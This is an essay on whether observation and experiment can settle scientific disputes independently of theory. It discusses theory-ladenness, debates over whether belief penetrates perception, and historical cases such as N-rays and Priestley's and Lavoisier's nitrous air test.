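# Whether Experiments Give Science a Theory-Independent Arbiter

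## What would a theory-independent arbiter be?

Scientists usually settle disagreements about the natural world by observation and experiment, and much of science's authority rests on the idea that the results don't depend on what the people involved believe. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over whether that idea is true. People need theories to produce a result, describe it and work out what it bears on, so a result that is supposed to decide between theories already depends on some. Philosophers call a result theory-laden when perceiving, describing or interpreting it depends on theoretical assumptions.

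Suppose a doctor believes that a patient's fever comes from a bacterial infection, prescribes an antibiotic, and predicts that the patient's temperature will be below 38 °C within two days. On the second morning, a nurse puts a mercury thermometer under the patient's tongue and reads 39.1 °C. This reading counts against the prediction only if many other things are true. Mercury has to expand steadily as it warms, and more than the glass around it does. The bore of the tube has to be even, and the marks have to be in the right places. The thermometer has to have stayed in long enough to reach the temperature of the mouth, and the mouth has to be a fair guide to the temperature of the rest of the body, which it isn't just after hot tea. The nurse has to have read the right line and written the number on the right chart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science*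 (2009), which Nora Boyd and James Bogen revised in January 2026, uses a similar case to make the point that if one of these claims is false, it can ruin the reading even if the nurse has never heard of it.

A hypothesis is a single claim that might be true or false, here that bacteria which this antibiotic kills are causing this fever. A theory is something larger, a body of general claims that explains and predicts many cases. The germ theory of disease is one, and so is the physics of how heat makes liquids expand. (Philosophers disagree about what theories consist of, sentences on one view and mathematical models on another, but the disagreement makes no difference here.) The theory under test is whichever theory or hypothesis the result is meant to support or undermine. Any further claim that someone needs in order to derive a prediction or read a result is an auxiliary assumption. The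 even bore of the tube is one, and so is the claim that the patient actually swallowed the pills. A prediction is what follows from all of these together. With T for the theory under test, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and P for the prediction:

(T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies P.

If P turns out false, it follows only that at least one of the statements on the left is false, and the thesis called holism starts from this point. T stands for whichever theory is being tested. When an instrument maker dips the thermometer in boiling water to see whether the mercury rises as far as it should, the test is of the physics of mercury and no longer involves medicine.

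To observe is to notice and record something roughly as one finds it. To experiment is to isolate, prepare or manipulate things in order to produce evidence. In Boyd and Bogen's example, looking at a berry's colour on the vine is observation, while pressing out its juice and adding reagents to test for copper is experiment. The distinction blurs in practice. Physicists have put detectors around the Great Pyramid to image its interior with naturally occurring cosmic rays, and it is hard to say whether that is observation or experiment. Both require theory, so "result" can refer to either.

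### The search for a neutral language

The logical empiricists, philosophers and scientists of the 1920s and 1930s, were the people who most wanted results free of theory. Many of them belonged to a discussion group called the Vienna Circle. *The Scientific Conception of the World* (Carnap, Hahn and Neurath, 1929), the group's manifesto, stressed what different people can grasp in common and called for "a neutral system of formulae". The manifesto held that an empirical statement gets its meaning by reduction to the simplest statements about what experience provides.

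The logical empiricists' reasons were partly political. Nazi ideologues held that Jews and "Aryans" think in fundamentally different ways, so physics suited to Einstein was unsuitable for German students. According to Boyd and Bogen, the logical empiricists answered that observational evidence should decide between theories, and that nobody's ethnicity or culture affects what follows from the evidence. Even someone whose anti-Semitism makes them distrust Einstein can read a measuring instrument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle*, merely asking for clear public claims and valid reasoning put the group in the middle of a political struggle at that time.

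It was less clear what a neutral report should contain. One proposal was that observers should describe only their own sensations, because they can be certain only of how things look to them. The nurse would then report something like "silvery line beside a black mark, now". Nobody else can check that, and words for private sensations are too coarse for fine measurement. Carl Hempel, a logical empiricist writing in 1952, preferred facts that anyone present could check, such as a pointer lining up with a mark, a test substance changing colour, or an amplifier clicking when wired to a Geiger counter. Under his proposal, the nurse reports that the top of the mercury stands at the mark 39.1. A doctor who thinks the infection is viral can look and agree, and so can someone who thinks that heat is a fluid.

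Doubts had begun inside the Vienna Circle twenty years earlier. Carnap had argued that protocol sentences, the basic records of who observed what, need no verification. Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, replied that a complete protocol has to name the observer and an act of perceiving, so it already contains interpretation. He also imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With the left hand, Kalon records that the room contained only a table, and with the right, that at about the same moment it contained only a bird. At least one record has to be discarded, and if one protocol can be discarded, then in principle any protocol can be. Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can never put it in dry dock.

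Doubt had grown stronger by 1962, when Kuhn wrote in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, that attempts to save the old picture with a neutral language of observation "now seem to me hopeless". His reason was that each attempt had started from a paradigm (the theories, model problems and methods that a research community shares) or from some part of everyday speech, and had then removed the words that were neither logical nor perceptual. The language that remained still carried expectations about nature, and it stopped working when those expectations proved false. Kuhn's diagnosis of these failures doesn't prove that nobody could succeed, and he allowed that someone might yet devise such a language.

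Nobody has found a neutral language for reporting observations. Boyd and Bogen report that the search failed and that most philosophers of science have abandoned it. *The Terminal Obsession* (2025), a chapter by John Norton, describes empiricists as having struggled without success even to say where the experiential content of science stops and the rest begins. A dissenting essay, *Theory and Observation in the Philosophy of Science*, calls the arguments against the distinction between theory and observation inconclusive, but concedes that there may be no hope of drawing the line by treating observation as non-theoretical. The aim behind the neutral language has lasted better, since people with opposed theories or politics still need evidence that all of them can check.

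### Four ways for theory to enter a result

Theory might affect what people perceive. Hanson (1958) argued for this in *Patterns of Discovery* with the example of two astronomers watching the dawn from a hill. Johannes Kepler holds that the earth moves and the sun stays fixed, while Tycho Brahe holds the reverse. The same light reaches both, and they would sketch the same bright disc on the same horizon. Hanson denies that they see the same thing and interpret it differently, because interpreting is something a person does and can be halfway through doing. When a line drawing of a cube flips from a box seen from above to a box seen from below, the viewer does nothing and the lines stay where they were. Hanson concludes that the organisation is part of the seeing. But he also grants that Kepler and Tycho see the same thing in one sense, which weakens the example somewhat, and nothing in it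 suggests that they would record different times for sunrise.

Siegel and Silins, in *Theory Dependence and Observation*, separate perceptual experience from perceptual belief and from attention. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. This knowledge changes the person's belief but not the experience. Whether theory ever changes the experience itself is a question for experimental psychology.

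Theory can also influence how investigators describe what they observe. An investigator might report that a patient has red spots, measles symptoms, or measles, and each report commits the investigator to more than the one before. The nurse can similarly report "mercury at 39.1", "temperature 39.1" or "still infected". Kuhn had a deeper worry, that two scientists might both write "temperature" but mean different things by it if one thinks of heat as a fluid and the other as the motion of particles. Boyd and Bogen think philosophers have overrated this danger. When anatomists argue over a dark spot in a micrograph, they want to know whether the stain caused it, and they rarely discuss what "spot" means.

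Theory also guides what people record. Kuhn argued that a follower of Aristotle, given a stone swinging on a string, would measure its weight, the height to which it had been raised and the time it took to come to rest, because in Aristotle's physics the stone is falling with difficulty. Galileo measured the weight, the radius, the angle and the time per swing, and only his list can yield the laws of the pendulum. The comparison is partly imaginary because, as Kuhn admits, the Aristotelians left no discussions of swinging stones. Boyd and Bogen take a modern case with higher stakes from the philosopher Kristen Intemann. Studies that find home birth less safe than hospital birth for low-risk parents in the United States typically count deaths, which are rare in both places, and leave out caesarean sections and episiotomies, which are fairly common in hospitals. More careful counting would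 not reveal harms that the researchers had decided not to record.

Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a 1906 book, that anyone who set all theory aside could neither adjust an instrument nor interpret what it showed. He thought a physicist always works with two pieces of apparatus, the physical one on the bench and an idealised one that theory puts in its place, and reasons about the second. A mercury thermometer requires only a little theory to get from the height of a column to a temperature, though people had to build the scale before they had any trusted thermometer to check it against. A functional brain scan requires far more. Researchers infer blood oxygen from radio signals and nerve cell activity from blood oxygen, then display the results as coloured patches on a screen, with statistical assumptions at every stage. Human eyesight does little except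 tell the colours apart at the end. Paul Feyerabend suggested in 1969 that scientists could do without it altogether, since they could test a theory just as well against the output of suitable equipment as against a record of what people perceived.

A change that closes one of these routes can widen another. A digital thermometer that prints its reading leaves almost no room for the nurse's expectations to distort it, but interpreting the reading as a temperature relies on the theory of electrical resistance.

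### Three standards

A "theory-independent arbiter" could mean any of three things. In the most demanding sense, it is a result that is theory-free, meaning that it depends on no theory at all. In a weaker sense, the result must be independent of the theory under test, but it may depend on any number of other theories. In the weakest sense, the result need only be able to contradict expectation, meaning that it could have counted against what the experimenters assume.

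The reading of 39.1 °C depends on theory, but not on the theory it is used to test. What the nurse has to assume about mercury, glass and mouths would be just as true if bacteria had nothing to do with fever. Duhem noted that physiologists likewise borrow their thermometers and galvanometers, and the theories behind them, from physics. He took little comfort from this, because a physiologist who trusts the physicists still performs "an act of faith in a whole group of theories", and a physicist who is testing physics has nobody else to borrow from. Peter Kosso is more hopeful in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998), where he says that circularity can be avoided if the theories that support an observation are different from the theory it serves to test. Duhem's complaint does show that a result is independent only relative to a particular theory. A thermometer reading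 that is independent of the doctor's hypothesis is not independent of the theory that mercury expands evenly.

The reading also contradicted what the doctor expected. An arbiter should be able to do this, but a thermometer stuck at 37 °C could not, and neither could a good thermometer on a ward where the staff treat every reading above 38 as a sign of a broken instrument. A result can be open to contradiction even when the experimenter assumes the theory under test. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he measured the charge on oil drops, but the philosopher James Woodward, whom Boyd and Bogen quote, points out that Millikan could have obtained values that fitted no such unit. Training doesn't reliably determine what people see either. Siegel and Silins cite the 1874 transit of Venus, for which observers practised hard on special models to spot the "black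 drop", a stretching of the planet's image against the sun. Most of them failed to see it during the transit.

None of this makes a result accurate. If a faulty thermometer showed random numbers, its readings would not depend on the doctor's hypothesis and would contradict it quite often.

Hanson, Kuhn and Feyerabend all attacked the theory-free standard, and on that point they have largely won. Boyd and Bogen report that philosophers have mostly given up hope of a pure observational basis for science. They add that a pure result would be useless even if someone could get one, because a number in a notebook has no bearing on a patient until someone assumes that it is the patient's temperature. They see no harm in such assumptions if they are correct. The harm would come if scientists could check them only by relying on the theory under test. Hanson, Kuhn and Feyerabend made that charge too,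 arguing that nobody can use evidence to test a theory without a prior commitment to it. This claim is much stronger than the denial of theory-free results, and as a universal claim it is false, since the doctor's hypothesis failed on a reading that did not depend on it. How often it holds in harder cases is still open. The answer matters for fields such as AI oversight (judging whether an AI system's outputs and conduct are correct, honest and safe), which often have no known right answer to check a judgment against. If physics has no theory-free results either, any advantage it has over these fields must lie in independence from the theory under test or in the chance of being contradicted.

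## Do beliefs change what scientists see?

The reading of 39.1 °C could count against the doctor's hypothesis because the mercury would have looked the same to anybody. If expecting the fever to fall made a doctor see the mercury stop at 37, the reading could never contradict that doctor, and a colleague with a rival diagnosis might see it stop somewhere else. So even the two weaker standards for an arbiter depend on how much beliefs change perceptual experience itself, and not only attention or judgment. Philosophers and psychologists call this cognitive penetrability.

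Hanson thought that theory deeply shapes what scientists see. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), quotes Hanson's claim that a physicist looking at an X-ray tube sees it in terms of circuit theory, thermodynamics, the structure of metals and glass, and quantum theory. Hanson says that an infant or a layman cannot see what the physicist sees. Kuhn agreed and looked to laboratory psychology for support. The experiments made him suspect that "something like a paradigm is prerequisite to perception itself".

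### Playing cards in the wrong colours

Kuhn's best-known evidence came from *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), in which Bruner and Postman tested 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe with a tachistoscope, a device that shows images for controlled fractions of a second. Each student saw five playing cards, of which between one and four had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black three of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, and the student said what they saw after every flash. The experimenters moved on to the next card once the student had named the current one correctly twice in a row.

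Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise the normal cards and 114 to recognise the trick cards, whose suits were in the wrong colour. They had identified every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but failed to identify about a tenth of the trick cards even at a full second. All but one student reported a trick card as a normal one at least once, for example by calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students gave in-between colours for the red trick cards, such as purple, brown or "black in red light". Sixteen became confused at some point, including one who was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

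Kuhn treated this as a small model of scientific discovery. Scientists first fit an anomaly into the categories they already have, then grow uneasy, and finally see it for what it is. He left open whether the comparison was a metaphor or a literal account of how the mind works.

Siegel and Silins object that a student's report of "six of hearts" doesn't show how the card looked. They say it would take further evidence to show that the red spade looked to the student the way a real six of hearts does. The reports of purple and brown cards are somewhat better evidence of a change in experience. Bruner and Postman's red paint was a little muddy, but they had used it on the normal red cards too, and only 15% of students gave in-between colours for those. Even so, someone trying to name a colour after seeing it for a twentieth of a second may be guessing.

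Students also overcame their expectations most of the time, identifying about nine-tenths of the trick cards correctly within a second. Those who had already seen two or three trick cards needed less than a quarter of the exposure time required for a first one. Six students complained that the symbols seemed to be upside down or reversed while they were still naming the wrong suit, so they were noticing a detail that contradicted their answer. The size of the effect is also uncertain. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one repeat of the study, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings don't fit an interpretation of "resistance to incongruities".

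### Fodor's argument from a stubborn illusion

Fodor accepted a good deal of the psychology that Kuhn relied on. The pattern of light on the retina is compatible with indefinitely many arrangements of objects, so the visual system has to infer which arrangement produced it, and it needs background assumptions to do so. But it doesn't follow that a scientist's theories affect what the scientist sees. Fodor pointed out that the visual system would also need access to everything the person believes, or at least to an arbitrarily large part of it.

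Fodor used the Müller-Lyer illusion as evidence that perception does not have access to everything a person knows. On the textbook explanation, the visual system treats the arrowheads as corners in depth, one nearer and one further away, and adjusts the apparent lengths of the lines to match. The visual system is therefore relying on a background assumption, yet the lines still look unequal to people who know this explanation. Fodor concluded that perception is probably the work of modules, mental mechanisms that draw inferences from a small fixed stock of information and cannot use the rest of what the person knows.

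If that is right, people with opposed theories can see the same thing, as long as what they disagree about is outside the fixed stock. Copernican astronomy seems to be outside it, since everyone who accepts the theory still sees the sun move across the sky. The dawn would then look the same to Hanson's two astronomers on the hill, even though they hold different beliefs about it.

Fodor thought that modules supply the appearances, and that a person then weighs these against everything else they know. He didn't claim that observation is infallible or that it settles what to believe. Hanson had complained that if Tycho and Kepler made the same observations, scientific controversies would be hard to understand. Fodor found controversy unsurprising, because evidence never strictly proves a theory. He thought Hanson should instead have tried to explain why scientists agree so often, and why they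 so often notice that a prediction they were fond of has failed. Shared appearances would help to explain both.

Fodor's argument is conditional, as he said himself. He was working out what follows if perception is modular, not trying to prove that it is. A few illusions that persist even when people know about them show that some beliefs don't affect some parts of vision, but it would take much more evidence to show that no scientific theory ever affects vision.

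### A bias that everyone shares

Paul Churchland, a philosopher whose earlier work Fodor had attacked, replied in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988) that modules wouldn't make observation neutral even if they existed. He defines an observation as neutral only if its truth doesn't depend on any general assumption about the world. Wiring an assumption into everyone's visual system, and then closing the system to correction, would give people "a universal dogmatism" without making the assumption true.

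Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, replied that nobody had been offering a guarantee of truth. On his account, the assumptions built into vision mostly concern how solid objects project onto a flat retina. These assumptions bias perception, but the bias is irrelevant to most of the disputes that scientists want observation to resolve. Two chemists who disagree about what happens when metal burns rely on the same geometric assumptions to read a balance, and those assumptions don't favour either chemist's view.

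The two philosophers were applying different standards. Churchland is right that modules wouldn't make observation theory-free. But Fodor needs observation to be independent only of the theory under test, and it can be, even if all observers share a bias, as long as the bias is irrelevant to the dispute. Sometimes the bias is relevant, as when the question is which of the two Müller-Lyer lines, which have arrowheads at their ends, is longer. But people can discover such a bias and correct for it, as they did in this case by measuring the lines with a ruler.

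Churchland also doubted that vision is unaffected by belief. Most people can learn to flip an ambiguous drawing at will, for example from a duck to a rabbit. Churchland took this to show that changing one's assumptions changes what one sees. Fodor replied that people flip the drawing by moving their eyes to a different part of it, after which the change is automatic. He compared them to someone who claims to control their heart rate by thought but actually does it by touching their toes a hundred times.

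### Changes that take years

Churchland's stronger evidence concerned training. People who put on lenses that turn the visual world upside down are badly disoriented, and knowing what the lenses do doesn't help. After about a week of walking around and handling things, they report that the world no longer looks inverted, and when they take the lenses off, they are briefly disoriented again. Churchland argued that perception must be very plastic if a week of practice can overturn something as basic as which way is up. He added that musicians learn to hear chords and absolute pitch, and that most people now learn to take in speech by eye when they learn to read.

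Fodor thought the lenses showed only that the brain can readjust the link between where a thing appears and where the hand must go to reach it, as it has to keep doing while a child grows. The lenses would be an extreme case, which fits the finding that subjects adapt well only if they can act on their surroundings. Those who are wheeled about passively hardly adapt. None of this suggests that someone could reshape their visual field by learning physics. Fodor said Churchland's argument from music needed three claims that Churchland had not established: that training alters hearing as well as knowledge, that the theory causes the change and not just the hours of listening, and that someone who learned acoustics instead of harmony would hear differently.

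By this stage Fodor and Churchland disagreed less than their tone suggests. Fodor had distinguished synchronic penetration, in which a belief alters what someone sees at that moment, from diachronic penetration, in which long experience gradually alters it. Churchland granted that merely adopting a belief doesn't usually change what anyone sees, and said that nobody on his side had ever thought it did, since Kuhn had written about skills that scientists acquire over a long apprenticeship. Fodor granted that nobody knew how far long training could go. *Two Types of Theories* (1995) draws the distinction differently, separating high-level theories, which people can change directly, from low-level ones, which they change through training. It argues that Churchland's claims lose their importance for the theory of knowledge because he doesn't deal adequately with this difference.

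Training seems to threaten experiments as a neutral arbiter only if it makes followers of rival theories see different things. A radiologist sees a tumour on an X-ray where a student sees grey fog, and this skill makes the radiologist's observations better evidence. Radiologists who disagree about what causes the tumour have usually had much the same training, so they are likely to see the same thing. Fodor's own test was whether scientists still agree enough about what they observe, despite the actual differences in their education.

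### Evidence since the debate

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a more precise version of Fodor's view in 1999. He argued that belief can direct attention before the early stages of vision and affect recognition after them, but can't interfere with the stages themselves. Belief can still have plenty of influence on what people see under this view, and Brewer and Lambert point out in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation* that Pylyshyn himself called vision as a whole penetrable by belief.

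Many psychologists later published experiments in which beliefs, wishes or moods appeared to change how things look. In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception*, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2016) argued that none of these experiments had shown such an effect, and listed six errors that they thought explained the results. Researchers had looked only for effects that would confirm their idea, and never for cases where the effect should disappear. They had mistaken changes in judgment for changes in perception. Their subjects had guessed the purpose of the study and responded to fit it. The pictures they compared had differed in simple features such as brightness. The subjects had merely paid attention to different things, or the effect had been on memory.

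Studies of hills provide a good example of obliging subjects. People wearing a heavy backpack judge a hill to be steeper than people without one do, as if effort affected vision. The effect disappeared when another team told its subjects that the backpack held equipment for recording their muscle activity. Firestone and Scholl also devised a test for the first error. People holding a long rod across their body estimate a gap in front of them as narrower, supposedly because it looks harder to get through. Firestone and Scholl asked subjects to show their estimate by adjusting a second gap of the same kind. If the rod really made gaps look narrower, it would affect both gaps equally and the distortion would cancel out. The estimates were still too narrow, so the rod had to be affecting something other than how the gap looked.

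Some critics objected that Firestone and Scholl had won part of the argument by definition, because directing attention is one way beliefs shape what people see. Whether the cause was vision or attention matters little to a scientist who has missed something, but it affects the remedy, since a colleague can tell an inattentive scientist where to look.

Researchers still dispute whether experience can slowly change perception, and the dispute centres on Fodor's favourite example, the Müller-Lyer illusion. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the Müller-Lyer lines to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. They reported a strong illusion among American students and hardly any among San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, and suggested that people acquire the illusion by growing up around buildings with square corners. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich argued in 2006 that these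 results made Fodor's main evidence suspect.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, reply that the Müller-Lyer illusion almost certainly isn't a product of culture. Guppies trained to find food at the longer of two lines swim to the Müller-Lyer line that looks longer to people, even though the fish grew up in a tank with only gravel and plants. The illusion also works with dots in place of arrowheads, and blindfolded people who trace a raised version with one finger make the same mistake to about the same degree. People born blind experience the illusion after surgery gives them sight. The early field studies also conflict. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest peoples in India saw a stronger illusion than the English did, the opposite of what the carpentry explanation predicts.

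Other illusions may vary more. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, Kroupin and colleagues used the Coffer illusion, which contains both rectangles and circles. Among British and American participants, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia, 96% saw only circles or saw them first. The team then tried further illusions, including some that researchers had assumed to be universal. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports that the rural Namibians often failed to see what was obvious to the British and American participants, and vice versa.

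These differences are large enough to make it hard to maintain that all people see everything alike, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that rival scientists can share observations. The Coffer pattern contains both shapes, so neither group is wrong about it, and growing up in a village is very unlike holding a theory. Amir and Firestone note that even a genuine cultural effect would be a slow change, which accounts of modules typically allow.

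Reading, one of Churchland's examples, has mixed effects on perception. Huettig, who worked on a large controlled study of literacy and illusions, told PsyPost in *carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* that learning to read substantially changes how people process faces and mirror images. It made no meaningful difference to the illusions. So Fodor was too quick to dismiss reading as educated guesswork, although scientists don't rely on face recognition to choose between theories, such as theories of combustion.

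### How bias gets into scientific work

Brewer and Lambert think theory sometimes alters perception, but that the effect is strong only when the stimulus is ambiguous or degraded, or when the judgment is hard. In one experiment they describe, Gunstone and White dropped an iron ball and a plastic ball in front of first-year college students. Students who had predicted that the heavier ball would fall faster were more likely to report that it had. Any difference in landing time would have been tiny. A prediction is far less likely to affect how someone reads a needle that points clearly to 10 on a scale.

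Scientists often work with poor signals, particularly when a subject is new. After finding moons around Jupiter, Galileo drew Saturn with a moon on each side. Brewer and Lambert report that for the next fifty years astronomers drew Saturn with moons or handles, and none drew rings. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which observers detected by judging slight changes in the brightness of a spark. About 100 scientists published some 300 papers on it. The American physicist Robert Wood then visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly disturbed the apparatus so that it could not have produced N-rays, but the observers still reported detecting them.

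Physicists settled a similar dispute in the 1920s without public embarrassment. Hans Pettersson's group in Vienna and Ernest Rutherford's in Cambridge both tried to break up atoms by bombarding them, and counted the fragments by watching through a microscope, in the dark, for faint flashes on a coated screen. Pettersson reported that many more elements broke up than Rutherford could confirm. In December 1927, James Chadwick visited from Cambridge and had the Vienna laboratory's counters, women hired for the task, repeat the observations without knowing what result to expect. Their counts now agreed with those from Cambridge.

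Chadwick's test doesn't reveal whether the counters had previously seen flashes that weren't there or had only been generous with doubtful ones. The difference would matter a great deal to Fodor and Churchland. It made none to the physics, because keeping the counters ignorant removed the bias in either case, and Chadwick could do it without a theory of perception. He also didn't need observers who were free of theory, only ones who couldn't tell which count would please Pettersson. (Laboratories later handed this sort of counting to electrical instruments, which have no expectations but need checks of their own.)

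The English physicist Arthur Worthington, who studied splashes from the 1870s, often saw irregularities but left them out of his published drawings, so his work is not a straightforward case of theory-laden seeing. He let drops of mercury or milk fall in a dark room, lit each one for an instant with a spark, and drew what he had seen. By timing the spark a little later for each new drop, he built up the history of a splash. His published drawings showed regular crowns and rays, but when he managed to photograph splashes in 1894, the photographs showed that real ones are lopsided. He then went back to his original drawings and found many irregular splashes among them. He had left these out because no irregularity ever occurred twice, so each one had seemed to be an accident that concealed the true form.

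Brewer and Lambert conclude that theories may influence scientists most when they gather, interpret and evaluate data, as in Worthington's mistake, and less when they look. Astronomers recorded Uranus at least 22 times before anyone knew it was a planet, and in some cases they ignored the observation. James Christy discovered Pluto's moon Charon in 1978 after noticing a fuzzy bulge on some photographs of the planet. He then looked for the bulge on older photographs, many of which he had already examined carefully for another purpose, and could work out the moon's orbit from them.

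Brewer and Clark Chinn have shown that beliefs also affect how people evaluate evidence, even when eyesight plays no part. They gave one group passages arguing that dinosaurs were warm-blooded and another group passages arguing that they were cold-blooded. Both groups then judged the same findings, and people found a result more believable if it agreed with what they had read.

Physicists have found a comparable pattern in their own most careful measurements. Published values of a physical constant tend to cluster for some years, until one experiment gives a value many standard deviations away and later results cluster around a new value. Brewer and Lambert report that physicists call this "intellectual phase locking", and joke that experimenters keep looking for errors in their equipment until they get the "right" answer. The experimenters in such a cluster may all have read their instruments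 correctly, but the accepted value influenced when they stopped looking for errors.

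## Can rival theorists agree on a result?

Two scientists can read the same instrument correctly and still record different things if they use the same words with different meanings. Kuhn and Feyerabend both argued in 1962 that this happens in science, because a scientific term takes its meaning from the theory around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of the word "planet". Ptolemy's followers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus's followers did the reverse. At noon on any sunny day, a Ptolemaic astronomer could truthfully report seeing a planet, and a Copernican would almost always have to deny it.

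Physicists can describe heat without saying what matter consists of, as in classical thermodynamics, or explain it as the motion of particles, as in kinetic theory. Feyerabend held that "temperature" means something different in each theory. If so, when one theory predicts 40 degrees and the other predicts 50, the predictions don't strictly contradict each other, and a thermometer can't show that one is right and the other wrong.

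The two astronomers can easily avoid the problem by writing "the sun", which is neutral between their two theories. They don't need a language that is neutral between all theories, which nobody has found.

### No common measure

Kuhn made a stronger claim, that rival schools may have no common measure for comparing their theories at all. His word for this, "incommensurable", comes from Greek geometry. If a unit of length fits a whole number of times into the side of a square, it never fits a whole number of times into the diagonal, however small the unit is. (In modern terms, the diagonal is √2 times the side, and √2 is not a fraction.)

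Kuhn thought that rival schools differ in their concepts and in the problems they expect a theory to solve. Many people at first rejected Newton's theory of gravity because it didn't explain why bodies attract each other, something that followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to do. Agreeing on the positions of the planets would not have settled that dispute. Most controversially, Kuhn held that scientists on either side of a revolution work in different worlds.

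Kuhn repeatedly said that incommensurable theories can be compared, though many readers took him to mean the opposite. His metaphor supports him, since the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, yet anyone can see that the diagonal is longer. Feyerabend also thought that an experiment could decide between incommensurable theories. His example was Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Einstein used kinetic theory to predict the character of this motion, and the theory gained support when the prediction came true. Kuhn later narrowed his claim to failures of translation within small groups of terms that scientists define through one another. The vocabulary of phlogiston, an eighteenth-century theory of burning, is a good candidate.

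### The swinging stone

Galileo timed each swing of a pendulum, while Kuhn's imagined Aristotelian, watching the same stone swinging on a chain, would have timed how long it took to come to rest. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn attributes these different measurements to different ideas about motion. For an Aristotelian, a heavy body moves by its own nature towards a resting place, and the chain only hinders it. Galileo had learned the medieval theory of impetus, which holds that a moving body carries an internal power that keeps it going. This power takes the stone up the far side, so each swing is a complete motion worth timing.

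Kuhn concluded that an Aristotelian and Galileo, watching a stone swing, would not be interpreting the same data in different ways, because "the data are not unequivocally stable". But the measurements each would make don't conflict. An Aristotelian could time a swing if asked, and Galileo could wait for the stone to stop. The example shows only that they would choose to measure different things, not that they would be unable to agree on a measurement.

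Galileo also made a mistake that his theory encouraged. He reported that a pendulum takes the same time to swing however wide the swing is, up to 90 degrees. A swing of 90 degrees to each side actually takes about 18% longer than a very small one. Kuhn admits that nobody can reproduce Galileo's finding and that Galileo's scientific successors had to discard it. So they discovered his mistake even though they had inherited his way of seeing the pendulum.

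### The nitrous air test

Chemistry provides a better test of Kuhn's claim, because two chemists with opposed theories made the same measurement. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, believed that burning and breathing release phlogiston into the air. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out because air can hold only so much phlogiston. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier came to believe that burning and breathing take a substance he named oxygen out of the air. In Kuhn's words, Lavoisier "saw oxygen where Priestley had seen dephlogisticated air".

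Priestley had invented a test of how good a sample of air was for breathing. The chemist fills a graduated glass tube with water and stands it upside down in a basin of water. The chemist then adds two measures of the air being tested, which push the water down, and one measure of "nitrous air", now called nitric oxide. Red fumes form and dissolve in the water, so the volume of gas shrinks and the water rises. When the water stops rising, the chemist reads its level.

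When two measures of ordinary air are mixed with one of nitric oxide, the three measures shrink to about 1.8. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, which reprints Priestley's account with notes, gives the modern explanation. About a fifth of ordinary air is oxygen, so two measures of air contain 0.4 of a measure of oxygen. The oxygen combines with twice its volume of nitric oxide, or 0.8 of a measure, and the product dissolves. This leaves 1.6 measures of nitrogen and 0.2 of unused nitric oxide.

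Priestley explained the same change differently. He thought the nitrous air was passing phlogiston to the other air, and that air already loaded with phlogiston could take little more. If the water rose only slightly, Priestley inferred that the sample contained a lot of phlogiston, and Lavoisier inferred that it contained little oxygen. Priestley taught Lavoisier the test, and according to Boyd and Bogen in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lavoisier reported the same water levels as Priestley even after he had abandoned phlogiston. The two men also gave similar figures for how long mice lived and candles burned in closed jars.

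Priestley and Lavoisier got the same misleading result. On 1 March 1775, Priestley mixed nitric oxide with a new gas, now called oxygen, that he had obtained by heating a red compound of mercury. The gas shrank about as much as ordinary air did in the same test, so he concluded that it was ordinary air. One measure of nitric oxide can use up only half a measure of oxygen, so two measures of pure oxygen leave a residue of 1.5, which is not very far from the 1.8 left by ordinary air. That April, Lavoisier read his *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals* to the French Academy of Sciences. He reported that his gas from the same source was "diminished like common air" and also concluded that it was the air itself.

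Priestley found his mistake within days. A candle burned in the gas left over from the test, when it should have gone out. A mouse lived for half an hour in the new gas, twice as long as it should have lived in the same amount of ordinary air. Priestley then went back to the water tube and kept adding nitrous air to the new gas. Ordinary air absorbs about half its volume of nitrous air before adding more increases the total volume, and the new gas absorbed more than four times as much. He judged it between four and five times as good as ordinary air, which is close to the modern figure, since pure oxygen contains about five times as much oxygen as air. He took the result to mean that the gas contained very little phlogiston.

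In 1778 Lavoisier published a revised version of his memoir, in which he described the gas as the purest part of the air and removed the sentence about nitrous air. The reading he removed was not wrong, but it no longer supported his view of the gas.

The chemists could share their readings because, for this purpose, Priestley's scale was the reverse of Lavoisier's. Cavendish, in *An Account of a New Eudiometer* (1783), described the test as a way to find the "degree of phlogistication of air". The Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Eudiometer* (1797) defined the instrument as measuring "pure dephlogisticated or vital air", combining both vocabularies in one phrase. It also helped that Priestley tried to keep his facts separate from his explanations. McEvoy (2015), in *Gases, God and the balance of nature*, notes that Priestley called phlogiston a "mere hypothesis", useful for finding new facts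 but of no lasting worth as an explanation.

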